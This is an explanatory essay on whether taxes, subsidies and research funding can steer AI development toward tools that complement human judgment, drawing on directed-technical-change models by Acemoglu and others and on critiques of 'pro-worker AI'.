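# Can policy steer AI development toward complementing rather than replacing human judgment?

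## What it means for AI to complement or replace human judgment

Artificial intelligence can advise a person who makes a decision, or it can make the decision itself. Developers decide which kind of tool to build partly based on what they expect to earn, and economists have long studied whether governments can change those expectations with taxes, subsidies, research grants and purchases. This work draws on the theory of directed technical change, which holds that expected profit determines which kinds of technology get invented, as well as how much. For AI, the question is whether the same instruments could favor tools that inform human decisions over tools that make them.

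*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) describes three hypothetical tools that an airline might buy for aircraft maintenance. The Aviation Maintenance Automator puts cameras, microphones and thermal sensors on a worker's hard hat and directs the worker through each inspection and repair. The worker needs some skill with hand tools and a willingness to follow instructions, but no certificate. The AMT Assistant (AMT is short for aircraft mechanics and technicians) recommends tests and procedures based on the photographs, diagnostic data and field notes that a trained technician uploads, and it fills in the regulatory paperwork. The technician weighs the advice and decides. AMT Liftoff trains the same technicians to work on spacecraft, a job that almost nobody holds yet. The United States had 161,000 aircraft mechanics and technicians in 2024, with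 median pay of $79,000. An airline with the Automator would have little reason to keep paying that much for skills it no longer needed.

AI complements human judgment when it makes a person's judgment better or more valuable and leaves the decision with that person, as the Assistant does. It replaces human judgment when it makes a decision that a person used to make, as the Automator does. A person still does the manual work in both cases, so counting workers would not distinguish them.

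Economists define "judgment" fairly narrowly. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) divide it into opportunity judgment, the ability to notice that something could be better, and payoff judgment, the ability to know which action suits a situation. A physician who has a diagnosis still needs payoff judgment to pick a treatment. They treat implementation skill, such as doing calculations or drawing plans, separately, and software substitutes for people in that work. In their simplest model, a worker finds the next improvement to a task with probability γ, each improvement is worth M, and the process stops the first time the worker finds none. The process is worth γM/(1 − γ) on average. A tool that makes improvements easier to make raises M. Each extra unit of M adds one unit of total value for a worker with γ = 0.5 and nine for a worker with γ = 0.9,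 so good opportunity judgment is worth more with the tool than without it. Payoff judgment also becomes more valuable, unless the tool leads people to cut their own effort too far. However, the calculation holds γ fixed, and Agrawal and colleagues note that generative AI supplies some of both kinds of judgment.

### Value, quality and authority

Arguments about whether AI complements people often conflate the market value of human expertise, the quality of decisions a person and an AI make together, and the person's authority over those decisions. One can increase while another decreases.

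Expertise earns a premium when a valuable activity requires it and few people have it. Automation can raise or lower that premium. After 1980, computers took over routine work from both bookkeepers and stock clerks. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, estimate that the average inflation-adjusted hourly pay of US bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks rose from $13.07 to $18.17 between 1980 and 2018, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. For stock and inventory clerks, pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43 and the number of workers rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million. The results differed because the remaining tasks differed. Software took over the simpler parts of bookkeeping and left problem-solving that fewer people could do. In the stockroom, it took over the tasks that needed training and left counting and shelving, which more people could do. Autor and Thompson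 find the same pattern across 303 occupations, although they concede that saturated demand could also explain the fall in accounting jobs. Either way, bookkeeping expertise became more valuable while many people who had it lost work.

Researchers who study people working with AI use "complementarity" in a different sense. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines it as a human–AI team performing better on a task than either member alone. If L stands for average error, the condition is L(team) < min(L(human), L(AI)). Suppose a radiologist misreads 10 scans in 100, an AI system misreads 6, and the radiologist with the system's advice misreads 8. The advice improves the radiologist's judgment, and in that sense the tool complements it. But the pair fails the researchers' test because the system alone makes fewer errors, and a hospital that cared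 only about errors would let the system decide. Keeping the radiologist in charge means two more misread scans per 100, and anyone who wants to steer AI toward complementing people has to explain why such extra errors are justified.

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a superior can always overrule a subordinate, but she learns enough to choose for herself only with probability E. The subordinate learns about the options with probability e and proposes the one he likes best. If the superior knows nothing, she approves his proposal, because a blind choice could turn out worse. The subordinate thus has real authority with probability (1 − E)e. On these assumptions, rubber-stamping is sensible when a superior has too many files and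 too little time. If a reviewer can study only one case in ten and an AI system makes a proposal for every case, the reviewer approves the system's proposals in the other nine. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) extends the argument to AI that picks and frames the options managers see, narrowing the choice before they sign off on it.

A better AI can lead people to put less effort into evaluating their options, even when they hold the final decision. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, derived this result by adding an AI to Aghion and Tirole's model. In a simple version, the person's effort is 1 − βE, where E is the probability that the AI works out what each option is worth, and β is the share of their maximum benefit that the person would get from the AI's choice. If β is 0.5, raising E from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers effort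 from 0.9 to 0.6. The result is theoretical, and experiments on people who work with AI are a better test of the effect's size.

A health insurer's claims office shows how widely value, quality and authority can diverge. Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In March 2023 ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reported that software at the insurer Cigna compared each diagnosis with a list of accepted tests and flagged mismatches, and that company doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Internal documents showed that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and disputed that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. The software applied fixed rules and was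 far simpler than a modern AI model, but a model could be used in the same way. On ProPublica's account, the review requirement sustained demand for doctors' credentials and the doctors kept formal authority, but their medical judgment contributed nothing.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls such arrangements "fictional human oversight". In real human oversight, a person can understand, question and overrule what an AI system does. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) takes four requirements for this from earlier work: the overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control, and the intention to do the job properly. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that European law contains both a weak and a strong version of oversight. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation covers decisions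 "based solely on automated processing", so adding a nominal reviewer might seem enough to take a decision outside its scope. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems, which a nominal reviewer does not provide.

The AMT Assistant could produce the reverse of the Cigna case. Repairs could improve while technicians still make the decisions, but veteran mechanics may earn less because novices could do work that only veterans used to do.

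### Five kinds of technological change

Acemoglu and colleagues focus on the market value of expertise. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They sort innovations into five kinds and take most of their examples from an electrician's work.

| Kind | Example | Value of human expertise | Labor's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
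| Labor-augmenting: workers do their existing tasks better or faster | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | Roughly unchanged |
| Capital-augmenting: a machine does its existing task better | A lighter, faster electric cable stripper | Up or down | Roughly unchanged |
| Automating: a machine takes over a worker's task | A robot that installs cable | Down | Down |
| Expertise-leveling: less expert workers take on experts' tasks | A pulse oximeter, which reads blood oxygen without a blood sample | Up for entrants, possibly down for incumbents | Unclear |
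| Task-creating: people do work that needs new expertise | Ethernet and fiber-optic networks | Up | Up |

The effect of the two augmenting kinds is uncertain because it depends on an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows a one percent change in another. Suppose better tools cut the price of installing cable by 10 percent. If the elasticity of demand is 2 (ignoring the minus sign), customers order about 20 percent more and total spending on installation rises by 8 percent. If it is 0.5, they order only 5 percent more and spending falls by more than 5 percent, leaving less money to pay electricians.

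Automation lowers the value of the expertise a machine supplies, so it matters which task the machine takes over. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors but resisted AI, including through a long strike in 2023. The scarce skill they are paid for is making up stories, not typing. Tools that let less specialized workers do experts' tasks help some workers and hurt others. A medical technician with an oximeter can do alone what once took a phlebotomist, a laboratory technician and a doctor or nurse, and the other workers' skills become less scarce unless they can move on to harder cases.

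New tasks avoid this conflict because nobody was doing the work before. When buildings began to need fiber-optic cabling, electricians who learned to install it benefited, and there were no existing fiber specialists for them to undercut. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore call only task-creating technology unambiguously good for workers, and AMT Liftoff is their example for AI. More than six in ten US workers in 2018 had a specialty that did not exist in 1940. New work can still pay badly, though. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehousing and delivery, where the necessary skills were easy to learn. The economist Joshua Gans objects to the whole definition, arguing that expertise commands a price because it is scarce, and that it becomes less scarce when more people are capable of the work.

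Most real products combine several of the five kinds, and the classification only partly matches the distinction between complementing and replacing judgment. An oximeter that helps a technician decide what a patient needs complements that technician, even if it reduces a phlebotomist's income.

### From a policy to a decision

A government that wanted more complementing AI would have to work through a chain:

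policy → expected profit → direction of research → finished tool → use at work → effective human control

A tax change or a purchasing rule must first alter what developers expect to earn from one kind of tool compared with another. Researchers must then change what they work on and produce something that functions. An employer must put the tool to its intended use, and the person who uses it must have real authority over the decision, in Aghion and Tirole's sense. Success at one step does not guarantee the next. (Whether governments should intervene at all is a separate matter, which depends partly on the argument of Acemoglu and colleagues that markets underinvest in pro-worker tools.)

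Whether an AI tool complements or replaces human judgment can depend on how employers use it as well as how it is designed. Acemoglu and colleagues compare Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant that guides custodial workers through their jobs and checks the results by computer vision, with Amazon Flex, the app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. They guess that the underlying technology differs little. The designers of Empowerment Companion mean it to support workers' autonomy, whereas Flex appears to serve central control. Acemoglu and colleagues cannot predict whether employers will use Empowerment Companion the way Amazon uses Flex, so a subsidy for tools meant to support workers could end up funding central control.

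Studies of the earlier steps often report their results as elasticities. If the elasticity of patents with respect to the price of fuel were 0.5, a 10 percent rise in the price would lead to about 5 percent more patents. This response is proportional to what already exists, so in a field with 20 patents a year, 5 percent more is one additional patent. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input or technology replaces another when their relative prices change. If it is 2, a 1 percent rise in wages relative to the cost of software leads firms to use about 2 percent more software per worker.

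Patents are a convenient way to count inventions because each has a date, an owner and a technical description, but Clancy, in *Can we learn about innovation from patent data?*, concludes that inventors patent fewer than half of their inventions. Most studies of entrants or winners of innovation prizes find matching patents for only 10 to 30 percent of them, though this is probably an underestimate, and patenting rates vary widely between sectors. Patent counts also change for reasons unrelated to invention. Griliches (1990), in *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators*, traced the fall in US patent grants during the 1970s to a tight budget at the Patent Office. He still judged patents "a unique resource" for studying technical change, and comparisons within one sector over time avoid some of these problems.

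The patent measure probably works even less well for software and AI. Developers can keep a model's weights and training data secret instead of patenting the model, and they can change what it does through further training or a new interface without filing a patent application. Patents also contain more information about how a system works than about who will be in charge of it. A patent on software that detects tumors may explain how the software reads a scan, but the hospital decides later whether a radiologist sees the result before the patient does.

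## How expected profit decides which technologies get invented

Economists suspected that prices influence what people invent long before they could explain how. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the British economist John Hicks argued that a change in the relative prices of labor, capital and other inputs spurs invention "directed to economizing the use of a factor which has become relatively expensive". If wages rise faster than the cost of machines, for example, inventors look for ways to use fewer workers. Economists call this induced innovation, and historians have used the idea to explain industrialization. H. J. Habakkuk (1962) argued that a shortage of skilled labor shaped the machinery Americans built in the nineteenth century, and Robert Allen (2009) argued that Britain industrialized first because its workers were expensive.

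*Localized and Biased Technologies* (Acemoglu, 2014) reviews how economists tried to turn Hicks's remark into a model in the 1960s. Charles Kennedy proposed an "innovation possibilities frontier", on which a firm can raise labor productivity faster only by raising capital productivity more slowly. The firm picks the combination that cuts its current costs fastest. If wages make up 70 percent of costs, a 1 percent gain in labor productivity cuts total costs by about 0.7 percent, while a 1 percent gain in capital productivity cuts them by about 0.3 percent. The firm therefore favors labor-saving innovation more when wages are a larger share of its costs.

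Critics, including Paul Samuelson and William Nordhaus, found this rule hard to justify. A firm would normally want the most profit over many years, which may not come from cutting today's costs fastest. But the models broke down if firms were assumed to maximize profit. A firm that doubles its workers and machines doubles its output, and if it also improves its technology, its output more than doubles. Every firm could then gain by growing further, so a market with many competing firms could not reach a stable equilibrium.

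Around 1990, growth theorists avoided this problem by separating inventors from producers. In their models, an inventor profits from a monopoly on a new machine, while the firms that buy the machine compete with each other. Acemoglu (1998), in *Why Do New Technologies Complement Skills?*, then let inventors choose between machines for skilled workers and machines for unskilled workers. (Michael Kiley published a similar model a year later.) When more people go to college, graduates' wages at first fall relative to other workers'. But the market for machines that graduates use also grows, so inventors develop more of them, and graduates' relative wages recover, possibly to above their earlier level. Acemoglu suggested that the rapid growth in the share of US workers with degrees during the 1970s may have contributed both to the fall in the college wage premium that decade and to the rise in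 inequality in the 1980s.

### Researchers choose between two fields

*Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) presents a more general model of two technologies that can partly substitute for each other, such as clean and dirty energy, preventive and curative medicine, or worker-friendly and automating machinery. Applied to AI, the two technologies would be AI that complements human judgment and AI that replaces it.

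A fixed number of researchers each choose one of two fields. A researcher who succeeds invents a new type of machine and becomes its only seller, but the price she can charge is limited because imitators could copy the machine at a higher cost. Producers in each field combine its machines with workers who specialize in that field, and customers choose between the two fields' products. If an invention earns more in one field, researchers move there until both fields pay the same. The profit they expect in each field depends on prices, market size, markups and past knowledge.

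A machine is worth more to its buyer if it helps make something expensive, so inventors have more incentive to develop such machines. Economists call this the price effect. The prices of other inputs matter too. If one field depends on fuel and customers can easily switch to the other field's products, higher fuel prices reduce the first field's sales and make research in it less profitable.

The market-size effect draws research toward machines that more people will use. The potential market for the AMT Assistant, the airline tool that advises trained technicians, depends on how many trained technicians there are. If airlines employed twice as many, a better version could earn about twice as much at the same price.

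A markup is the margin an inventor can charge over the cost of making a machine. A higher markup raises the profit on each sale but also reduces sales. In Acemoglu's model, the gain outweighs the loss unless the markup is already very large, so research goes toward fields where sellers can charge higher markups, even if their products are no more useful.

Past knowledge can make researchers more productive in the field where it accumulated. One reason, which Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz gave in 1969, is that people who use a technique learn how to improve it and similar techniques, but not very different ones. Acemoglu represents the strength of this effect, called path dependence, with a number δ between 0 and 1. If one field has twice as much accumulated technology as the other, a researcher there makes new inventions at 2^δ times the rate, other things being equal. With δ = 0 she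 has no advantage, and with δ = 0.3 she is 23 percent more productive. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found this kind of path dependence in the patents of car-industry firms in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016).

### When market size outweighs price

The price and market-size effects often pull in opposite directions. If the number of trained technicians doubles, the market for their tools doubles, but their work also becomes more plentiful, so its price falls. Acemoglu (2002) showed in *Directed Technical Change* that which effect is stronger depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two fields' workers.

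In the 2023 model, doubling the number of workers in one field multiplies the relative profit from inventing for them by 2 through market size and by 2^(−1/σ) through price. With σ = 2, the price term is 0.71, and relative profit rises by a factor of 1.41. Customers switch readily to the more plentiful product, so a modest price cut is enough to sell it. With σ = 0.5, customers barely switch, the price term is 0.25, and relative profit halves. The two effects cancel when σ = 1. A government that trained more diagnosticians would therefore encourage invention of tools for them if automated diagnosis were a close substitute for human diagnosis, but discourage it if automated diagnosis were a poor substitute.

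Wages complicate Hicks's argument further. Acemoglu reports that, under fairly weak conditions, when one kind of labor becomes scarcer, technology changes in a way that lowers those workers' relative wage. This holds even when σ is below 1 and inventors concentrate on making the scarce workers more productive. Nothing else substitutes well for what those workers produce, so customers soon have enough of it, and the workers' relative pay falls. The electricians in the earlier example face the same risk when better tools make them faster.

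Growth in the supply of a skill can eventually raise its pay if σ > 2 − δ. With σ = 2 and δ = 0.3, a 10 percent increase in the relative number of skilled workers lowers their relative wage by about 5 percent before technology changes. Once inventors have responded, skilled workers' relative wage is about 7 percent higher than it was originally. Acemoglu uses the same framework to suggest why technology favored skilled workers for much of the twentieth century but unskilled workers during early industrialization. He also suggests that a large push for higher wages, such as the one in continental Europe in the 1970s, may have led inventors to favor capital over labor.

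### The equilibrium condition

These incentives fit into a short formula. Let n be the ratio of complementing to replacing technology, measured by the number of machine types that researchers have invented in each field. A researcher's earnings in complementing AI, relative to replacing AI, are

relative earnings = B × n^(−1/σ) × n^δ

B is a bundle of all the relative incentives that do not depend on n: market size, markups, input prices, the difficulty of research and any subsidy. The term n^(−1/σ) is the price effect of the technology itself. As complementing tools improve, people produce more with them, the price of that output falls, and the next tool earns less. The term n^δ is path dependence, which works the other way, because each advance makes the next one easier. Researchers stop moving when relative earnings equal 1, and solving for n gives

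n = B^(σ/(1 − δσ))

Suppose the two fields start out equal, with 50 researchers in each, and a subsidy raises the relative profit of complementing AI by 20 percent, so that B rises from 1 to 1.2. If σ = 2 and δ = 0, the exponent is 2 and the technology ratio rises by a factor of 1.44. At that point the fall in prices has canceled the subsidy. In the new equilibrium, 59 researchers work on complementing AI and 41 on replacing AI.

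If δ = 0.3, complementing research still pays about 12 percent more when the ratio reaches 1.44, because researchers in that field have more knowledge to build on. Researchers keep moving into it until the ratio has risen by a factor of 1.2⁵, or about 2.5. At that point, 65 researchers work on complementing AI and 35 on replacing AI. The values of σ, δ and the subsidy are illustrative.

Only relative profit matters in this calculation. A tax that took one-sixth of the profits from replacing AI would have the same effect as the 20 percent subsidy. A 20 percent subsidy to both fields would have no effect. The calculation gives the long-run result. In the dynamic version of Acemoglu's model, all researchers work in the field that is behind its new equilibrium level until it catches up, then divide between the two fields again.

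The result becomes very sensitive to path dependence as δσ approaches 1. With σ still at 2, the same subsidy raises the ratio about sixfold if δ = 0.4 and 38-fold if δ = 0.45. Small errors in measuring δ could therefore cause large errors in predicting a policy's effect.

Acemoglu estimates both parameters for three areas. For automation, he uses patents from 66 countries whose workforces aged at different rates. For medicine, he uses research articles and the burden of 279 diseases. For energy, he uses clean and dirty car patents from 3,412 firms that faced different fuel prices. The last column of the table shows the result of the same 20 percent change in relative profit in each area.

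| Case | σ | δ | Exponent | Technology ratio rises by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration, no path dependence | 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.44 |
| Illustration, some path dependence | 2 | 0.3 | 5.0 | 2.49 |
| Medical research | 1.10 | 0.07 | 1.2 | 1.24 |
| Automation | 1.69 | 0.23 | 2.8 | 1.66 |
| Clean and dirty cars | 2.73 | 0.19 | 5.7 | 2.81 |

Automation is the closest of these to AI that replaces human judgment, and Acemoglu uses it to argue that markets direct too much research to automation. But the patents mostly concern machines that take over manual production work, so they may be weak evidence about machines that make decisions. The estimate of δ is also imprecise, with a standard error of 0.14, so the data are compatible with anything from no path dependence to a δ of about 0.5. Estimates over ten-year instead of five-year periods are similar, with σ at 1.85 and δ at 0.24,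 but some other specifications produce considerably stronger path dependence.

### When research tips into one field

So far the price effect has been strong enough to keep researchers in both fields. When δσ exceeds 1, path dependence is stronger than the price effect. An advance in one field then makes further research there more profitable, and almost any starting point leads to only one technology improving.

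If σ = 2 and δ = 0.6, then δσ = 1.2 and relative earnings are B × n^0.1. In this example, AI that replaces human judgment has a four-to-one head start over AI that complements it, so n = 0.25, and the two fields are otherwise equally attractive, so B = 1. Work on AI that complements judgment then earns 13 percent less. If researchers compare only current earnings, they all choose AI that replaces judgment, and their work widens the gap.

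A 10 percent subsidy for complementing AI would not move any researchers, because its expected profit would still be about 4 percent below that of replacing AI. Raising the subsidy to 20 percent would put it about 4 percent above, and all the researchers would switch. The government could end the subsidy once complementing AI had overtaken replacing AI, because the accumulated knowledge would then keep researchers there. If it ended the subsidy too early, say at n = 0.8, complementing research would again pay slightly less and the researchers would go back.

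The formula for n now gives a tipping point instead of the value where n settles. The tipping point is n = 1 without a subsidy, 0.39 with the 10 percent subsidy and 0.16 with the 20 percent subsidy. Complementing AI starts at n = 0.25, so only the larger subsidy puts it above the tipping point. A subsidy of about 15 percent is enough to move researchers at n = 0.25, but the government needs about 26 percent if it waits until n has fallen to 0.1.

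When δσ is below 1, a temporary subsidy can change the technology ratio, but once it ends, researchers return to the neglected field until the old ratio is restored. A government that wanted a lasting change would have to keep paying the subsidy. All three of Acemoglu's main estimates of δσ are below 1, at roughly 0.1 for medicine, 0.4 for automation and 0.5 for cars.

### Combining a tax with a temporary subsidy

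The best-known argument for temporary intervention comes from climate economics. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models an economy that can produce with clean or dirty inputs. Dirty technology starts ahead, and advances in each field build only on earlier advances in the same field (δ = 1 in the later model). Research therefore ends up concentrated in a single field whenever σ is above 1. Without a policy, all researchers work on dirty technology, its lead grows, and pollution eventually causes an environmental disaster.

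A large enough subsidy moves all the researchers into clean technology. Once clean technology is advanced enough, research on it is profitable without the subsidy, so the subsidy can end. The subsidy need not reduce long-run growth.

Whether the subsidy is enough to prevent the disaster depends on how easily clean inputs can replace dirty ones. In the model, users abandon dirty inputs as clean ones improve if the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1/(1 − α), where α is the share of machines in production. This threshold is 1.5 if machines account for a third. If the elasticity is between 1 and 1.5, the subsidy still redirects research, but the use of dirty inputs keeps growing as the economy grows, so the government has to keep intervening. If it is below 1, a temporary subsidy has no lasting effect even on research.

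The middle case could plausibly occur in AI too. Researchers could all switch to developing tools that complement human judgment while employers kept expanding their use of existing tools that replace it. A policy that redirected research would then fail to stop the replacement of human judgment at work.

Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the best policy combines a carbon tax with a research subsidy because each corrects a different problem. The tax makes polluters pay for the harm their emissions cause. The subsidy is needed because researchers ignore how much their discoveries will help later researchers in the same field. A government could rely on the tax alone, since it also discourages dirty research. But redirecting research this way would generally require a higher tax, and people would lose more consumption in the meantime. For AI, the equivalent would be a charge on tools that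 replace human judgment, in proportion to any harm from their use, plus temporary support for research on tools that complement it.

Acting early is also better in the 2012 model, because dirty technology improves while the government waits and clean technology does not, which makes the period of slow growth during the later transition longer. In a numerical example, Acemoglu and colleagues tried elasticities of 3 and 10 and annual discount rates of 0.1 and 1.5 percent. In three of the four combinations, the best policy redirected all research to clean technology immediately. With the lower elasticity and the higher discount rate, the switch came after about 50 years.

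These results depend heavily on the assumption that each field builds only on its own past. Acemoglu's later estimates for cars imply much weaker path dependence, with δ at 0.19 instead of 1. If that is right and the 2023 model is otherwise a fair description, a temporary subsidy would not permanently redirect car research, although a permanent one could have a large effect. Car patents cover only part of the energy sector, so this does not refute the 2012 result, but it weakens the case for expecting a short intervention to be enough.

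Acemoglu and colleagues also consider technologies that reduce pollution from existing machines without replacing them. Subsidies for these technologies have to be permanent, because improving them makes the old technology more useful and does not drive it out. Some oversight tools may likewise make AI that replaces human judgment more useful. A dashboard that lets a supervisor audit an automated claims system becomes more useful as more claims go through that system. Funding research on such dashboards might improve the supervisor's control, but it would give the insurer no reason to return decisions to its staff.

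### Assumptions that matter for AI

The model has a fixed number of researchers, so anyone who joins one field has to leave the other. Acemoglu notes that he could easily let the number grow with pay, and for questions about the technology ratio this makes little difference. The size of the workforce matters more for a government that wants less replacing AI. In the example with σ = 2 and δ = 0, the subsidy cut the number of researchers in replacing AI from 50 to 41. If developers could instead recruit 22 people from outside AI, the number in complementing AI could rise to 72 while 50 continued to work on replacing AI, which gives the same ratio of 1.44.

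Researchers in the model also care only about income and judge their prospects correctly. Acemoglu acknowledges that fashion and professional reputation also influence real researchers, such as AI researchers who prize algorithms that match human performance. Such preferences would act like an extra term in B. A subsidy might have to be larger to overcome them, and an economist who looked only at profits would misjudge the size needed.

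Finally, the two technologies are separable. Knowledge can spill over from one field to the other, but each invention belongs to one field and earns its profit there, so a government can subsidize complementing inventions without subsidizing replacing ones. This assumption is reasonable for a solar panel and a coal furnace, but less so for a general-purpose AI model, which has some uses that complement people and others that replace them. If an improvement to such a model advances both fields by the same percentage, n does not change, no matter how large a subsidy paid for the improvement.

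## Whether the market builds too much replacement

In the model just described, researchers work wherever they expect the most profit. This is a problem only if profit is a poor guide to what an invention is worth to society. In the climate model, the problem was pollution that producers did not pay for. Anyone who wants governments to steer AI needs to identify a similar harm from replacing human judgment, one that the buyers and sellers of AI ignore. Showing that companies build a lot of AI that replaces people is not enough, because replacing people may be the more useful application.

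Acemoglu and colleagues believe that too little investment goes to AI that makes workers' expertise more valuable, but they admit that no authoritative estimates exist and that they rely on anecdotes. Acemoglu (2023) had earlier set out what would count as a market failure. He thinks companies and scientists are better than governments at finding promising inventions, but that some distortions in their incentives are systematic. He focuses on distortions that economists can measure, such as harm to third parties, because a government can correct those without guessing which technology will succeed.

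### Why private and social gains might differ

A firm deciding whether to automate compares the cost of a machine with the wage it would save. The cost to society of employing someone is lower than the wage if that person's next-best job pays less. Suppose a claims assessor earns $30 an hour and could earn $25.50 elsewhere, and software does the same work for $28 an hour. The firm saves $2 an hour by buying the software, but the assessor loses $4.50, so together they are $2.50 worse off. Automation is inefficient in this way only when the software costs between $25.50 and $30. If it cost $5, automation would be efficient, although the assessor would still lose $4.50.

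Economists call the extra $4.50 a rent, and firms may target jobs that pay rents for automation. Suppose software costs $28 an hour in each of two jobs. Workers in the first job earn $30 and could earn $29 elsewhere, while workers in the second earn $32 and could earn $24 elsewhere. Automating the first job saves the firm $2 an hour and leaves society $1 better off, while automating the second saves the firm $4 and leaves society $4 worse off. The firm therefore has more reason to automate the second job, even though society would be better off if people kept doing it.

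Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence from Acemoglu and Restrepo (2026) that firms target high-rent tasks and that workers' earnings suffer. Managers may even choose technology that lowers total productivity if it increases the share going to managers and shareholders by enough. Where relations with a union are bad, managers may automate to weaken it. Similarly, in the model in *Steering Technological Progress* (2021), by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, firms whose workers have bargaining power choose innovations that make those workers easier to replace, even if production becomes less efficient. People whose judgment is hard to replace often have bargaining power, so the argument plausibly applies to them.

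Developers may have their own reasons to favor replacement. The leading AI companies have built their skills and customer relationships around automation software for businesses. Tools that make employees more valuable may need years of further investment and could compete with products these companies already sell. Start-ups face similar incentives if they build on the large companies' platforms and hope to sell to them. This argument is weaker than the one about wages, because a rival could profit by supplying complementing tools if employers would pay for them. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that the market might correct itself in the long run. The failure would last only if something held rivals back, such as the dominance of a few firms or a large head start in automation research.

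Researchers also care about prestige. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether people could tell its conversation from a human's, and many AI researchers have since treated matching human performance as the field's highest goal. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) calls the result the "Turing Trap": the field puts too much effort into imitating people and too little into helping them do new things. In 1960 the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a different goal, a close partnership between human brains and computers. An article in the British magazine Prospect credits ideas like his with the computer mouse, hyperlinks and the internet. These successes show that tools that complement people can be hugely valuable, but not that researchers neglect such tools today. Acemoglu, who shares Brynjolfsson's worry, concedes that it is hard to establish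 objectively whether enthusiasm for a research topic is a fad.

### A rough estimate for industrial automation

The gap between wages and the social cost of labor is the easiest of these problems to measure. Studies find that people who lose their jobs see their wages fall by about 15 percent on average. Acemoglu treats this fall as the part of their pay that exceeded the social cost of their labor. He combines it with estimates of how many jobs industrial robots eliminate and concludes that automation is worth about 7 percent less to society than to the market. He assumes that inventors charge the same markup on automation technologies as on others.

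The equilibrium formula from the previous section gives the size of the resulting distortion. Here n is the ratio of automation technology to other technology, and a 7 percent reduction in the relative value of automation means B = 0.93. Acemoglu's estimates of σ and δ for automation give an exponent of about 2.8, so the best ratio for society is 0.93^2.8, or 0.82, times the market's. Moving to the best ratio would be worth about 1 percent of consumption.

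The result varies a lot with the assumptions. If only half of workers earn rents, the best ratio is 0.91 times the market's and the loss is 0.2 percent. Using only OECD countries, which are mostly rich, gives 0.34. Patent data from individual firms give either 0.47 with a loss of 3 percent or 0.61 with a loss of 2 percent. All these versions find too much automation because Acemoglu assumes that automation harms others on balance, so his calculation could not have found that the market automates too little. He says readers should interpret the results with "ample caution".

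The 15 percent wage loss is also an average for displaced workers in general, and a radiologist or claims assessor might lose much more or much less. If the estimate applied to AI that replaces judgment, the formula would imply a fairly modest correction, equivalent to a 7 percent charge on the profits from inventing that AI.

### Valuable expertise and capable workers

Gans argues that the definition of pro-worker AI contradicts itself, because a tool that makes more people capable also makes their expertise less scarce. Education has the same effect. People who could read and write once earned a premium, which universal education eroded. Nobody concludes that education is bad for workers, but Gans argues that by this definition its effects on them would be mixed.

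Acemoglu and colleagues can reply that the value of expertise depends on demand as well as scarcity. The job title "data scientist" dates from 2008, and by 2024 the United States had 246,000 data scientists, with median pay of $113,000. The expertise still paid well after many more people had acquired it, because companies had found so many uses for it. The definition is therefore not contradictory, although the premium may not last. Acemoglu and colleagues expect that a later version of AMT Liftoff, their hypothetical tool for training spacecraft technicians, would expose the first generation of technicians to new competition.

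They can answer the point about education by saying they never claimed that "pro-worker" and "socially desirable" always mean the same thing. But if a technology can be good for society without being pro-worker, then calling a technology pro-worker is not a sufficient reason to subsidize it, and the case for steering has to rest on the market failures.

In a related objection, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argue that automating one person's task can widen another person's opportunities. In taxi driving, for example, navigation software replaced the knowledge of streets that had kept many people out of the job, and ride-hailing apps let almost any adult with a car and a phone take it up. According to figures from Acemoglu and colleagues, the number of US taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose by at least 60 percent between 2000 and 2018, while their average earnings fell from 67 to 55 percent of the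 national average. Drivers' combined earnings therefore rose by at least 30 percent relative to the average worker's pay, although established drivers probably lost.

Supporters of steering disagree on how to classify such tools. Acemoglu and colleagues decline to call ride-hailing pro-worker because it made drivers' expertise cheap. Korinek and Stiglitz cite navigation systems as AI that complements labor, because they let people with little knowledge of an area work as drivers. In their model, if machines are poor substitutes for workers, which they consider the more realistic case, a government that wants higher wages should favor innovations that make machines more productive over ones that make workers more productive. Better machines leave workers as the scarce input, which raises their pay.

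This objection is a serious problem for any policy that rewards or taxes tools according to whether they automate a task. It is less damaging to the argument about wages, which allows that some automation does more good than harm, but a fair calculation would have to count both the new drivers' gains and the old drivers' losses. Higher total pay also does not mean that people are using more judgment, since the software still picks the route whoever is driving.

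Some critics doubt that governments could predict such effects. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, gives the example of cash machines, which many people expected to eliminate bank tellers. Instead, the machines made branches cheaper to run, and banks opened more branches and moved tellers into customer service. The post argues that businesses are better placed than planners to spot such opportunities, and that higher productivity will eventually raise wages.

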